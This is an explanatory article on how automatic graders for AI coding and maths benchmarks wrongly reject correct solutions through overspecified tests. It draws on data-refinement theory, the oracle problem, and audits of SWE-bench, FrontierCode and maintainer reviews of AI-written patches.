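# Checks That Reject Correct Solutions: When a Grader Tests the Form of an Answer Instead of What It Does

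## What a checker does and how it rejects correct work

AI developers use automatic checks to judge most of the answers, programs and actions that their models produce. A script compares an answer with a key, a set of tests runs a program, or a second model grades a response. These checks pass some wrong work and reject some correct work. Correct work often fails because the check requires something the task didn't specify, such as a particular function name or the exact wording of an error message.

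Suppose two programmers each write a function that should return the distinct items of a list. Given [3, 1, 3, 2], the first function keeps the items in order of first appearance and returns [3, 1, 2]. The second sorts them and returns [1, 2, 3]. Both are correct, but the test requires the output to equal [3, 1, 2], so the second function fails.

Real benchmarks contain this fault. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, collected 974 short Python tasks, each with three tests, and then edited some of them by hand. Where a function returned unique values and their order did not matter, they changed the test to compare sets instead of lists. Their models saw the tests in the prompt and could have inferred the required order from them, but most later coding benchmarks hide the tests. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, found a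 test that required a fixed order for a de-duplicated list. Three human annotators had cleared the task, and nearly all the leading AI agents solved it, presumably because they chose the same order as the test's author. This is one reason such a fault can go unnoticed for years.

The *specification* is everything the solver learns about the task, here a single sentence. The *checker* is the program, model or person that decides whether a solution passes; researchers also call it a grader, verifier or oracle. A *reference solution* is one known correct solution, and people often base the checks on it. An *open detail* is a choice that neither the specification nor established convention settles, such as the order of the items here. A check is *overspecified* if it requires a particular choice for an open detail and would therefore reject some reasonable correct solution.

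### Four verdicts and two error rates

A solution is correct or wrong, and the checker accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The names most papers use are in brackets.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Solution is correct** | Correct acceptance (true positive) | False rejection (false negative) |
| **Solution is wrong** | False acceptance (false positive) | Correct rejection (true negative) |

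Each kind of error has its own rate, and the two rates have different denominators. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, define them as conditional probabilities:

- false rejection rate = P(checker rejects, given that the solution is correct), the share of correct solutions that the checker rejects;
- false acceptance rate = P(checker accepts, given that the solution is wrong), the share of wrong solutions that the checker accepts.

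Many papers report precision and recall instead. Recall is the share of correct solutions that the checker accepts, so it equals one minus the false rejection rate. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. It falls as the false acceptance rate rises, but it also depends on what share of all the solutions checked were correct.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, 600 correct and 400 wrong, and the checker has a false rejection rate of 14% and a false acceptance rate of 1%. It accepts 516 correct solutions and 4 wrong ones. Precision is 516 out of 520, above 99%, and recall is 86%. The model's measured score is 52%, though its true score is 60%. If the same checker, with the same error rates, grades a weaker model that writes 100 correct solutions and 900 wrong ones, it accepts 86 correct solutions and 9 wrong ones, and precision drops to about 91%.

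The first set of numbers is close to what Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured for three popular programs that compare mathematical answers by hand-written rules. On responses from a strong open model, all three had a precision above 99%, while recall averaged 86%. A pass from such a program is therefore very good evidence that the answer was right, and a fail is much weaker evidence that it was wrong. (GPT-4o supplied the labels for what was really correct, and agreed closely with human judges on a sample of 1,000.)

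The share of *rejected* solutions that are correct is a third figure, and it is easy to confuse with the false rejection rate. In the worked example, it is 84 out of 480, or 17.5%, while the false rejection rate is 14%. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of about 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which turned out to be correct. This audit can't be used to calculate the share of all correct responses that the checker rejected, because it left out the responses that passed.

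A program normally has to pass every test, so adding tests can only shrink the set of programs that pass. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) notes that more tests can only reduce false acceptances, but they can also reduce the pass rate of correct programs. Some machine-generated tests in that work had inputs so large that verified-correct programs timed out, and others were so strict that the researchers later dropped the affected problems.

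False rejections are also harder to prove. One wrong program that passes is enough to show that a test is weak. But as Aggarwal and Hu note, a failure alone doesn't show whether the program or the test is wrong. Someone has to judge the program against the specification, which is usually a few informal sentences.

### Why checks pick up accidental choices

People use a checker to find out whether a solver did the task, and often whether it has some more general ability. No script measures either of these directly, so they have to be inferred. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides this inference into two parts. Task validity means that a solver should succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the checker should accept if and only if the solver succeeded. An overspecified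 check breaks outcome validity because it rejects some solutions that accomplish the task.

Whoever designs a check has to decide what counts as success. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a model that reaches a correct final answer through faulty steps. Accepting that answer is right if the designer cares only about the answer, but it is a false acceptance if the designer wants valid reasoning. An error rate therefore means little until someone has stated what the check is supposed to detect.

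Checks usually end up testing details the specification leaves open because someone copied them from one solution's output. An engineer writes a solution, runs it, and writes an assertion that the output must equal what she saw. Part of that output follows from the specification and the rest from choices she made, perhaps without noticing, but the assertion requires all of it to match.

The SWE-bench family of coding benchmarks reuses such tests on a large scale. Each task gives an AI agent a software repository and a description of a problem, usually a bug report from GitHub. The tests come from the change that human developers made to fix the problem. *Evaluation tests* fail before the fix and must pass after it; *regression tests* pass before the fix and must still pass after it. The agent sees neither set. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes much of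 the trouble to the tests' origin, because developers wrote them to validate one specific change, often after a long exchange between maintainers and contributors, and never meant them as a standard for every possible fix. A test that requires an exact return value works well for guarding code that already returns that value, but it can reject correct solutions when it is used to grade other people's code.

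One of Aggarwal and Hu's examples comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. According to the bug report, a date-selection widget should not crash when a request contains an enormous year, month or day. The evaluation test requires the widget to return exactly the string "0-0-0" for such input, but the report never mentions that string. The widget already returns whatever the user submitted for other invalid dates, and a programmer could sensibly extend that behaviour to enormous numbers, which would fix the crash but fail the test.

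The usual sanity check does not catch this problem. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends writing a reference solution for each task and confirming that it passes, which shows that the task is solvable and the graders are set up correctly. This is worth doing, but a reference solution will always pass an overspecified check copied from it, because it contains every accidental choice that the check requires. A second correct solution, written by someone who has not seen the first, is more likely to expose the problem.

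### Other faults that fail correct work

Besides overspecified checks, four other faults cause good work to fail. Loosening the comparison is the natural way to repair an overspecified check, but it does not properly repair any of the other faults.

**The answer key can be wrong.** If the key has a minus sign where there should be a plus, a solver who works out the true value fails, and one who repeats the author's mistake gets full marks. A wrong key rejects every correct answer, whereas an overspecified check still passes correct solutions that happen to share the author's choice. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many disciplines, and revised 1,143 of them. They used separate labels for "incorrect answer" and "ambiguous statement". On items where the original question or answer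 had been wrong, the accuracy of eight leading models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on average. Expert review does not reliably prevent such errors. Epoch AI, the research group behind the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, once estimated from a second review of a random sample that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. The June 2026 update described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* addressed errors in 42% of the problems, a figure that does not separate wrong keys from other errors.

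A broken environment can make a checker reject correct work. For example, a correct patch can pass under one version of Python and fail under another. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) lists such differences, including Linux versus Windows, among the defects of the original SWE-bench. Running the reference solution helps detect this problem, because it fails in the broken environment too.

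**Some checks test functionality nobody requested.** The same OpenAI article describes a task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The original change fixed three problems with one function, and its tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fix that one correctly and then fail the tests for the other two. Unlike an overspecified check, which rejects one way of doing the requested task, these tests penalise the solver for not doing work it was never asked to do. The benchmark's maintainers have to drop the extra tests or add the missing requests to the description.

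**Some prompts have several valid readings.** Austin and colleagues found a task in their collection that asked for a function "to count the number of squares in a rectangle". A rectangle two units by three contains six unit squares, or eight squares if the 2 × 2 ones count as well. Two competent programmers could return different numbers because they interpreted the question differently. In the example with the list of distinct items, both programmers answered the same question but wrote the result differently. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict, and this task does not meet it until someone rewrites the prompt.

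Researchers do not all classify these tests the same way, so published figures for "overly strict" tests do not always count the same thing. In its February 2026 audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenAI separated "narrow" tests, which enforce implementation details, from "wide" tests, which check unrequested functionality. By July it had renamed the wide tests "underspecified prompts", which attributes the same mismatch to the task description instead of the test. Aggarwal and Hu count at least one case of extra functionality as overspecified. The bug report concerns a single text filter, but the test also requires that two number objects of a special type can be added together.

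### Who relies on the verdicts

The most visible users are people who compare models. SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models, and a difference of a few points can decide which system looks best. False rejections can change the ranking because they may not lower every system's score equally. A system that tends to make the same choices as the test author passes where an equally able one fails.

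Developers also use the results when deciding whether and how to release a model. OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing whether a model could cause severe harm. OpenAI adapted SWE-bench for that purpose in 2024, and its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* listed overly specific tests, which can reject correct solutions, first among the areas to improve. In a safety assessment, rejecting a correct solution is arguably more worrying than accepting an incorrect one, because it makes a model look less capable than it is.

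Training runs depend on a checker's verdicts most directly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model produces several responses to a problem, a checker scores each one 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. A correct response that the checker rejects gets the same 0 as a wrong one.

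## Deciding which differences between solutions matter

Two programmers who solve the same task will write different code and sometimes produce different output. The check's designer has to decide which of those differences should change the verdict. For the list of distinct items, the check should reject an answer that omits an item but accept the items in any order. Computer scientists found a precise way to state this question in the 1970s and 1980s, while trying to prove that one way of storing data could safely replace another.

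### Equivalent solutions should get the same verdict

Write a ~ b if solutions a and b differ only in ways that do not matter for the task. The relation ~ should be an *equivalence relation*, which means that it meets three conditions:

- every solution is equivalent to itself (a ~ a);
- if a ~ b, then b ~ a;
- if a ~ b and b ~ c, then a ~ c.

An equivalence relation divides all possible solutions into separate groups, called equivalence classes. If only the order of a list is irrelevant, [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 3] are in the same class and [3, 1] is in another. The easiest condition to break is transitivity, which requires that if A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C, then A is equivalent to C. "Within 0.01 of each other" breaks it, because 1.000 and 1.008 differ by 0.008, as do 1.008 and 1.016, but 1.000 and 1.016 differ by 0.016.

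A checker V gives each solution a verdict, accept or reject. The design requirement is then:

if a ~ b, then V(a) = V(b).

An overspecified check violates this. Suppose the specification leaves the order open but the check requires ascending order. The check rejects a correct program b that keeps the items in order of first appearance. Adding a line to b that sorts the result before returning it gives a new program a. The two programs differ only in an open detail, so a ~ b, yet the check accepts a and rejects b. The same argument works for any overspecified check, since a correct solution that it rejects can be changed to match its requirements by altering only open details.

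A checker can give equivalent solutions the same verdict and still be bad. A checker that rejects everything does this, and so does one with a sign error in its answer key, provided it accepts every way of writing the wrong answer. The designer has to decide which solutions are equivalent and also which classes of equivalent solutions are correct.

The designer needs an equivalence relation that people can justify from the specification and apply before they know whether a solution is correct, such as "the same items in any order". Putting all correct solutions in one class and all wrong ones in another would not help, because placing a new solution would already require knowing whether it was correct.

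### One queue, stored in two ways

A standard tool for showing that different-looking data are equivalent comes from Hoare (1972), in *Proof of correctness of data representations*, although he described the paper as little more than a formalisation of other people's work. A programmer thinks about an abstract object, such as a queue or a set, while the computer stores something more complicated. He, Hoare and Sanders, in *Data Refinement Refined*, later summarised the method. An *invariant* is a condition on the stored data that must hold at the start and after every operation. An *abstraction function* maps the stored data to the abstract value that they stand for. If f is an operation on the stored data x, F is the matching operation on the abstract value, and A is the abstraction function, the programmer has to prove that

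A(f(x)) = F(A(x)).

Updating the stored data and then interpreting it must give the same result as interpreting it first and then performing the abstract operation.

A queue returns items in the order they arrived. One programmer stores it as a single list, adding items at the end and removing them from the front. Another uses two stacks, which are piles where items are both added and removed at the top. She adds new items to the input stack and removes items from the output stack. If the output stack is empty when she needs to remove an item, she first moves everything across from the input stack, one item at a time, which reverses the order and leaves the oldest item on top.

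Add 1, 2 and 3 to both queues and remove one item. Both return 1. The first programmer's list is now [2, 3]. The second programmer has an empty input stack and an output stack which, written from bottom to top, is [3, 2]. Her abstraction function reverses the output stack and appends the input stack:

A(input, output) = reverse(output) + input = [2, 3] + [] = [2, 3].

For the single list, the abstraction function returns the list itself, which is also [2, 3]. The two-stack version passes Hoare's test for every operation. Adding an item puts it at the end of the input stack, which is the end of the queue. Removing one takes the last item of the output stack, which is the front of the queue. Moving the items from the input stack to the output stack changes both stacks but not the queue, because reversing a reversed list restores the original.

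A test that requires the stored data to equal [2, 3] rejects the second programmer's queue. A test that removes two more items and expects 2 and then 3 accepts both queues. In fact, the test on stored data would be unreliable even if everyone used two stacks, because the contents of the stacks depend on the order of the earlier operations:

| Operations | Input stack | Output stack | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|
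| add 1, add 2, add 3, remove | [] | [3, 2] | [2, 3] |
| add 1, add 2, remove, add 3 | [3] | [2] | [2, 3] |
| add 1, remove, add 2, add 3 | [2, 3] | [] | [2, 3] |

Every abstraction function defines an equivalence relation in which two pieces of stored data are equivalent if the function maps them to the same abstract value. Jones (1990) makes this point in *Data Reification* about abstraction functions, which he calls retrieve functions. He had built Hoare's idea into the Vienna Development Method (VDM), a way of developing programs from mathematical specifications.

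Jones also describes a student project that failed to record a difference that mattered. The students stored a spell-checker's dictionary as nested arrays, with one level for each letter. This worked for "and" and "ant", but it couldn't show whether "an" was also a word, so a dictionary with "an" and one without it were stored identically. The students had to add a marker for the end of a word.

Checkers that simplify answers before comparing them can fail in the same way. In the task about distinct items, a test author might turn both lists into sets to ignore order. But a set also drops duplicates, so a function that returned its input unchanged would pass. Sorting both lists instead ignores order and still catches duplicates.

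### Implementation bias

In VDM, a specification is a mathematical model of the system, and that model can contain accidental choices. Jones gives the example of a queue model that never deletes anything, but keeps a list of every item ever added and a counter of how many have left. The list [a, b, c] with counter 1 and the list [b, c] with counter 0 both represent the queue [b, c], and no sequence of adding, removing and testing for emptiness can distinguish them. Different states that the allowed operations can't distinguish are *observationally equivalent*, and Jones calls a model that contains them *biased*. He and colleagues equate freedom from this implementation bias with what the computer scientist Robin Milner called full abstraction.

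Bias matters when someone tries to prove another queue correct against the model. Under Jones's basic rules, the proof needs a function from the new queue's data to the model's states. An ordinary queue has discarded the items that left, so no function can recover them and the proof fails, even though the queue works correctly. A queue that stores even more history than the model does can pass. Jones also worked out more general rules that avoid this problem by allowing a relation in place of a function. He stresses that the model that never deletes would be acceptable as an implementation, and it is a poor choice only as the standard for judging other implementations.

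Jones found very few biased specifications when he applied his test to existing formal ones. This is only mildly reassuring for benchmarks, because the people who wrote those specifications were trying to be abstract, whereas many evaluation tests began as checks on one particular program. Another of his examples, the formal standard for the programming language PL/I, is closer to an ordinary test suite. It contained many sequences and no sets, partly because of a feeling that sets might be too abstract for the standards organisation. The order of some of these sequences had no effect on anything, but a reader had to go through the remaining 300 or more pages to find out which ones. A test that compares two lists creates the same problem, because the comparison looks identical whether or not its author cared about the order.

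Some specifications allow results that are not equivalent. Jones describes a pool of free memory buffers with an operation that can choose any free buffer but must remove it from the pool and hand it out. One program may hand out buffer 3 and another buffer 7. The results and the remaining pools differ, but both programs are correct. Comparing a solution with one reference solution, however loosely, is the wrong approach here.

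He and colleagues' definition of refinement covers such cases. One data type refines another, abstract type if every complete program that uses the first can produce only results that the abstract type allows. A test for the buffer pool should therefore check whether the buffer was free before and is missing from the pool afterwards.

### The oracle problem and the choice of observations

Most testers have no formal specification, only an input, the program's behaviour and some idea of what should have happened. A *test oracle* is a procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect, and the difficulty of finding one is called the *oracle problem*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys 694 publications on the subject. In 245 of them, researchers derived the oracle from existing material, such as an earlier version of the system, along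 with any accidental choices it contained.

Barr and colleagues write D(a) when the oracle accepts a piece of behaviour a, and G(a) when a really is correct. G is the "ground truth", which nobody can know except in trivial cases. They define two properties:

- an oracle is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a), so that it makes no false acceptances;
- an oracle is *complete* if G(a) implies D(a), so that it makes no false rejections.

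An overspecified check is incomplete because it rejects some correct solutions. It may still be sound, meaning that every solution it accepts is correct, so it can look trustworthy to someone who only checks the solutions that pass.

In this definition, a is a record of what the tester did to the program and observed, and it need not include the program's code. Barr and colleagues let the observations include output, database contents, running time, power consumption and heat. Any deterministic checker must give the same verdict to two solutions with identical records. If the record leaves out a queue's stored data, the checker cannot reject the queue because of that data. Choosing what to record is thus a simple way to enforce an equivalence relation between solutions.

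But the equivalence holds only for the chosen observations, and Jones uses a queue to show how much that choice matters. If the operations add an item, remove and return one, and test for emptiness, both the values in the queue and their order matter. If removal discards the item without returning it, [a, b], [b, a] and [c, d] become indistinguishable, and the queue could be replaced by a count of its items. If there is no removal at all, it is enough to record whether the queue is empty.

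A tester who observes more can tell apart queues that looked the same before. Timing each removal can show that one removal from the two-stack queue is slow, because the program is moving a thousand items from one stack to the other, and that the next 999 are fast. Measuring memory can distinguish the model that never deletes anything from an ordinary queue.

Solutions can also differ in how they report errors. When someone removes an item from an empty queue, a program might return a special value, return an extra result or raise an exception. Jones recommends leaving this choice out of the specification, since it depends partly on the programming language. He would even leave open which error the program reports when two apply at once, so that the programmer can check for them in either order.

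People do rely on details like these. The opening chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* describes Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. Once an API (the functions that one piece of software offers to others) has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever its documentation promises. The chapter's main example is the order in which a program gets items back from a hash-based set, a structure for fast lookup that usually guarantees no order. Programmers rely on the order anyway. Some languages shuffle it to stop them, but some code now uses the shuffled order as an inefficient random-number generator.

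Taken to its limit, Hyrum's law implies that any observable difference between solutions could harm some user. One user's program may give up if a reply takes longer than two seconds, another's may run on a device with little memory, and a third may have a script that searches a log for the exact words of an error message. But a checker that treated every observable difference as important would accept only copies of the reference solution. It should instead test what the specification and convention promise, not everything a user could conceivably notice. Some time limit is fair even if the specification gives none, because a program that takes a century to finish is useless. The limit should be based on the needs of the task, not on the speed of the reference solution.

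Existing behaviour deserves more protection than new behaviour. If people's scripts already rely on an error message, rewording it can break them, so a regression test may reasonably check for the old text even though the task never mentions it. Nobody can depend yet on a message the solver has yet to write, so there is less reason to test its exact wording.

### Sorting what a check requires

In *On the Nature of Bias and Defects in the Software Specification Process*, Straub and Zelkowitz argue that the same detail can be part of "how" a program works for one person and part of "what" it must do for another, so the common advice to specify or test only the "what" just shifts the problem. For example, the designer of a large program can choose a function's name and arguments, but the programmer who writes the function has to use them. By the same reasoning, a benchmark can fairly require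 a function name that the task gives, but not one that the solver would have to guess. If a task asks for a particular internal structure or for code of a certain quality, that is also a requirement like any other.

Straub and Zelkowitz define implementation bias more broadly than Jones does, as an arbitrary constraint on the possible solutions. Let P be the set of systems that solve the problem and S the set that satisfy the written specification. Bias shows up in P − S, the good solutions the specification excludes, and defects show up in S − P, the bad ones it allows. They write that most specifications have both problems. If S is the set of solutions a check accepts, P − S contains its false rejections and S − P its false acceptances. A check can have many of both, so evidence that it is too lenient does not rule out that it is also too strict.

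Whether a requirement is arbitrary depends on where it came from. Straub and Zelkowitz count an organisation's convention for naming variables, adopted to make maintenance easier, as a real requirement even when nobody has written it down. *Fictitious* requirements, in contrast, are ones a reader assumes but nobody imposed. A requirement's status can also change over time. At a NASA software laboratory, the specifications for satellite simulators practically contained a program design in FORTRAN, the language everyone there used. This made the work easier until the first project in another language, Ada, when the team had to rewrite the specifications before it could start. Straub and Zelkowitz conclude that their model gives no definite method for detecting bias, because nobody can be sure where every requirement originated.

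People can still go through a check item by item, using the following procedure, which is adapted from the instructions Aggarwal and Hu gave to language models.

1. List everything that the check requires of a solution. This includes every function, class and field that it uses, every value, type, order and message that it expects, and any internal part that it replaces with a stand-in.
2. Mark each requirement as stated, settled by convention or open. For a stated one, quote the sentence in the specification. For a convention, say which one. A specification that mentions a function does not thereby settle every value the function returns.
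3. For each open requirement, describe a correct solution that would violate it, or explain why no reasonable solution would.

A reasonable solution is one that a competent developer could plausibly write from the specification, even if it is uncommon. Contrived solutions do not count, and neither do those that handle the exact example in a bug report but fail on similar inputs.

Suppose the specification reads: "Write a Python class Queue with methods add and remove. The remove method returns the oldest item. Removing from an empty queue is an error." The test creates a queue, adds 1, 2 and 3, removes an item, inspects the stored data, and tries to remove an item from an empty queue.

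| What the test requires | Status | Correct solution that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| A class Queue with methods add and remove | Stated | None |
| The first removal returns 1 | Stated | None |
| Queue() works without arguments | Convention: the task gives no settings to pass | None that is reasonable |
| A field called items equals [2, 3] | Open | The two-stack queue |
| The error is an IndexError | Open | A queue that raises Empty |
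| The message is "queue is empty" | Open | One with the message "nothing to remove" |

The type of error is the hardest difference to classify. Python raises an IndexError when a program removes an item from an empty list, but its queue module has an exception called Empty for much the same situation. Both conventions are established, so neither choice is a mistake. The test can still require some exception, since Python programs normally signal errors that way, and a queue that silently returned nothing would rightly fail.

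## When the internal structure is a fair thing to check

A test that looks for a field called items inside a queue is unfair, because nobody who uses the queue needs that field. But a checker sometimes needs to look at more than output. When a queue is kept in a single Python list, each removal from the front makes Python move all the remaining items forward by one place. A test with three items can't detect this. Emptying a queue of a million items this way takes about 500 billion moves, whereas a two-stack queue moves each item once. Both queues return the right items in the right order, but the single-list queue is too slow for a user with a million items.

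### What tests of output can miss

Judging a program by its behaviour works well if the tests cover all the behaviour that matters. In practice, tests cover only a limited number of inputs to the current version of the program. The program may cause problems on other inputs, or later when somebody has to change it, and a person who reads the code can sometimes predict these problems.

A login function might paste whatever the user types into a database query. It works for ordinary names and passes tests that use them, but an attacker can type a database command instead. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), the agent that solved the most tasks, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of them, but 79.3% of that code was insecure. Newer models have done much better, though on different tasks. For *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), researchers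 ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 five times on each of 48 tasks and told it to verify that its code behaved as specified. The code worked in 94.2% of attempts and was secure in 87.1%, but on six tasks all five attempts were insecure.

Speed is similar, because a change that makes a program faster should not change its output, so ordinary tests pass both before and after it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, found that more than a third of the fixes changed some tests, but only one in nine included a test of performance.

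Security and speed are still behaviour, so a grader can test them by attacking the code or timing it. When such a test is practical, it is better than a rule about the code. Timing the queue with a million items is fairer than banning lists, because it accepts any fast design, including ones the test's author never thought of. A grader has to read the code when nobody can list all the attacks in advance.

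Maintainability is harder to observe, because bad structure causes problems only when someone edits the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests it without prescribing any structure, by checking only the program's external behavior. An agent writes a program, then extends its own code to meet several new versions of the specification. One task begins with a tool that searches Python files. Later versions add JavaScript and C++, and then Go, Rust and Java, so an agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout has to rewrite it repeatedly. None of the agents completed any of the 36 problems, and the best passed 14.8% of the 196 stages.

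Orlanski and colleagues also measured how much of a program's complexity was in functions that were already complicated, and this share rose in 77% of runs. Prompts asking for cleaner code made the first version cleaner, but the code then deteriorated at the same rate, and correctness fell by 2.3 percentage points. A complexity score is therefore a weak reason to fail a particular solution.

In some tasks, the structure is the goal. A teacher who asks students to write their own sorting algorithm can fail a student who calls the library's sort function, even if the output is correct. Employers set similar conditions. *ANCHOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents follow explicit conditions, including constraints on their tools and the order of their steps.

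### Would a maintainer accept the code?

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, has twice compared test results with human review. Its August 2025 *Research Update* tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average, and the agent could not see the tests. It passed all the human-written tests in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, one per task, and judged that none could be merged into the project without changes.

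Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type problems, and two had other quality problems. One didn't do the core of the task properly, a behavioural failure that the tests missed. The reviewers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch. Four patches is a very small sample, and both projects have unusually high standards, as METR points out.

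In a much larger follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell them who had written each patch. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, the most common fault of the passing patches in the first study, because nobody had properly prompted the agents to write tests.

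The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The models scored about 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' verdicts than by the tests.

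Some of those rejections have nothing to do with structure. Besides poor code quality, the main reasons the maintainers gave included breaking other code and failing to fix the reported problem, and better tests could catch both of these. If a merge proves that a patch was acceptable, the maintainers also wrongly rejected 32% of the human patches. They were reviewing old issues without the projects' usual automatic tools, and standards may have changed since. Even so, a checker that copies one maintainer's preferences will probably reject a lot of work that another would accept.

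METR also looked for valid patches that the tests had rejected. The maintainers reviewed 31 rejected patches, covering 27 issues, and found valid ones for only one issue. This suggests that the tests were too lenient far more often than too strict, at least in these three projects, although the sample is small.

### FrontierCode and the LOG_WARNING example

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision whether to merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each. The developers turned their own standards into two kinds of criteria. *Blockers* are faults that would stop a merge, such as wrong behaviour, poor performance or edits to unrelated files. *Non-blockers* cover qualities such as style and readability. A patch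 that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score.

Tests and scripts check some of the criteria, and a language model judges others by reading the changes. On complex tasks, a model adapts the tests to each solution's names and wording. To find false rejections, each task's writer also has to write a valid solution that differs from the reference and see whether it passes, although a solution by an independent programmer would be a better check on the grader.

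In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. The new version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 led it with 45.5%.

The claim that FrontierCode is more accurate than its rivals needs care. Lu and colleagues first say that its false positive rate is 81% lower than that of SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, but later give 81% as the reduction in all misclassifications, which include false rejections. An overall reduction could come entirely from fewer false acceptances. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the scores. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises the company's own model with its score of 50.0% on an earlier version of the benchmark. On the newer version, however, SWE-2 drops from third to sixth among the eight models that Cognition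 compares.

One of the published tasks shows how a structural blocker works. In a C++ program, the solver has to "encapsulate all warning logs" in a new function, LOG_WARNING(), which must add the prefix "warning:" and always print to standard error (std::cerr), the output channel for problems. The solver must use this function for every message of the form "warning: <message>" in the code.

Some warnings run over several lines. In simplified form, the blocker requires this:

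```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr     << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text. Lu and colleagues object that the second version depends on LOG_WARNING() and std::cerr writing to the same channel, which may not stay true. If a maintainer later redirects warnings to a file, its first line will go to the file while its second line still appears on the screen.

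The specification entitles the checker to fail the second version and require the whole message to go through LOG_WARNING(). The task says to encapsulate *all* warning logs, and the second line of a warning is part of the warning. Someone who takes "<message>" to mean the line after the prefix could argue that the model did what the task asked, since it called the function once for each warning. But the first reading is better, because the point of such a function is to control every warning from one place.

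It may not require the single chained statement. A programmer could store the channel that LOG_WARNING() returns and send each line to it separately:

```cpp
auto &out = LOG_WARNING();
out << "This removes identifiers.\n";
out << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

This version works equally well after the redirection. A grader who looked only for the recommended form would reject it, while a more flexible one might accept it. The benchmark could remove this uncertainty by changing LOG_WARNING() to write to a file, running the program and checking that the file contains the entire warning. That test would reject Claude's version and accept the other two.

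The penalty is harder to defend than the requirement. A patch that splits its warnings this way but gets everything else right scores zero, the same as an empty patch. As Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes, Cognition publishes both a pass rate and a score, but a patch has to clear every blocker to pass, so neither number shows how many patches behaved correctly.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

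FrontierCode's task descriptions are deliberately short, about a third as long as those of SWE-bench Pro. Cognition argues that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications, and that most benchmarks test little else. Users want an agent that can take an informal request and work out the rest. The second version of FrontierCode therefore has criteria for "thoroughness", which cover things a solver should infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and a neighbouring function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) also makes filling the gaps in a request part of the task.

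A small experiment shows why people hold this view. A developer asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal clone of git, which programmers use to track versions of their files. The result passed some simple tests, but it let users commit and modify files outside the project's own folder. The instructions did not cover this. By the usual standards of benchmark auditing, a test for it would be too strict, and the remedy would be to add a sentence to the instructions. But if the task's author does this for every danger and edge case, the task tests only whether the model follows instructions, not whether it would have thought of the dangers itself. In a handful of runs, a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, still allowed access to outside files three-quarters of the time.

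The opposing view is that it is unfair to fail a solver for a reasonable choice that the task left open. Wu, in *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, describes a task that asked for a simulation of photosynthesis in a leaf. An AI agent reviewing the task tried other scientifically defensible constants and equations in place of the author's, and some of them failed badly. Wu at first refused to add anything to the instructions, reasoning that an agent with all the constants would only have to write code. But the hidden solution belonged to a recognised family of models, and a plant physiologist who picked another family would have failed without making any mistake.

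Wu's remedy is to name the family but leave out its constants and equations. The principle is to "give the context needed to make the target unique", and nothing more. A solver still has to find the right papers, choose the right values and make the calculation converge. The task stays difficult, which preserves most of what the first side wants, but an expert who reasons correctly can now pass.

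*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for code between requirements that the prompt states, requirements that follow from the prompt together with the project's documented behaviour, and incidental choices in the reference solution. One task asks a program to accept a format and a file name joined by a colon, as in "csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv". The reference solution also handles file names that contain colons, but many of the agents' solutions do not. Yao and colleagues treat this as a defect in the prompt and don't fail solutions for it.

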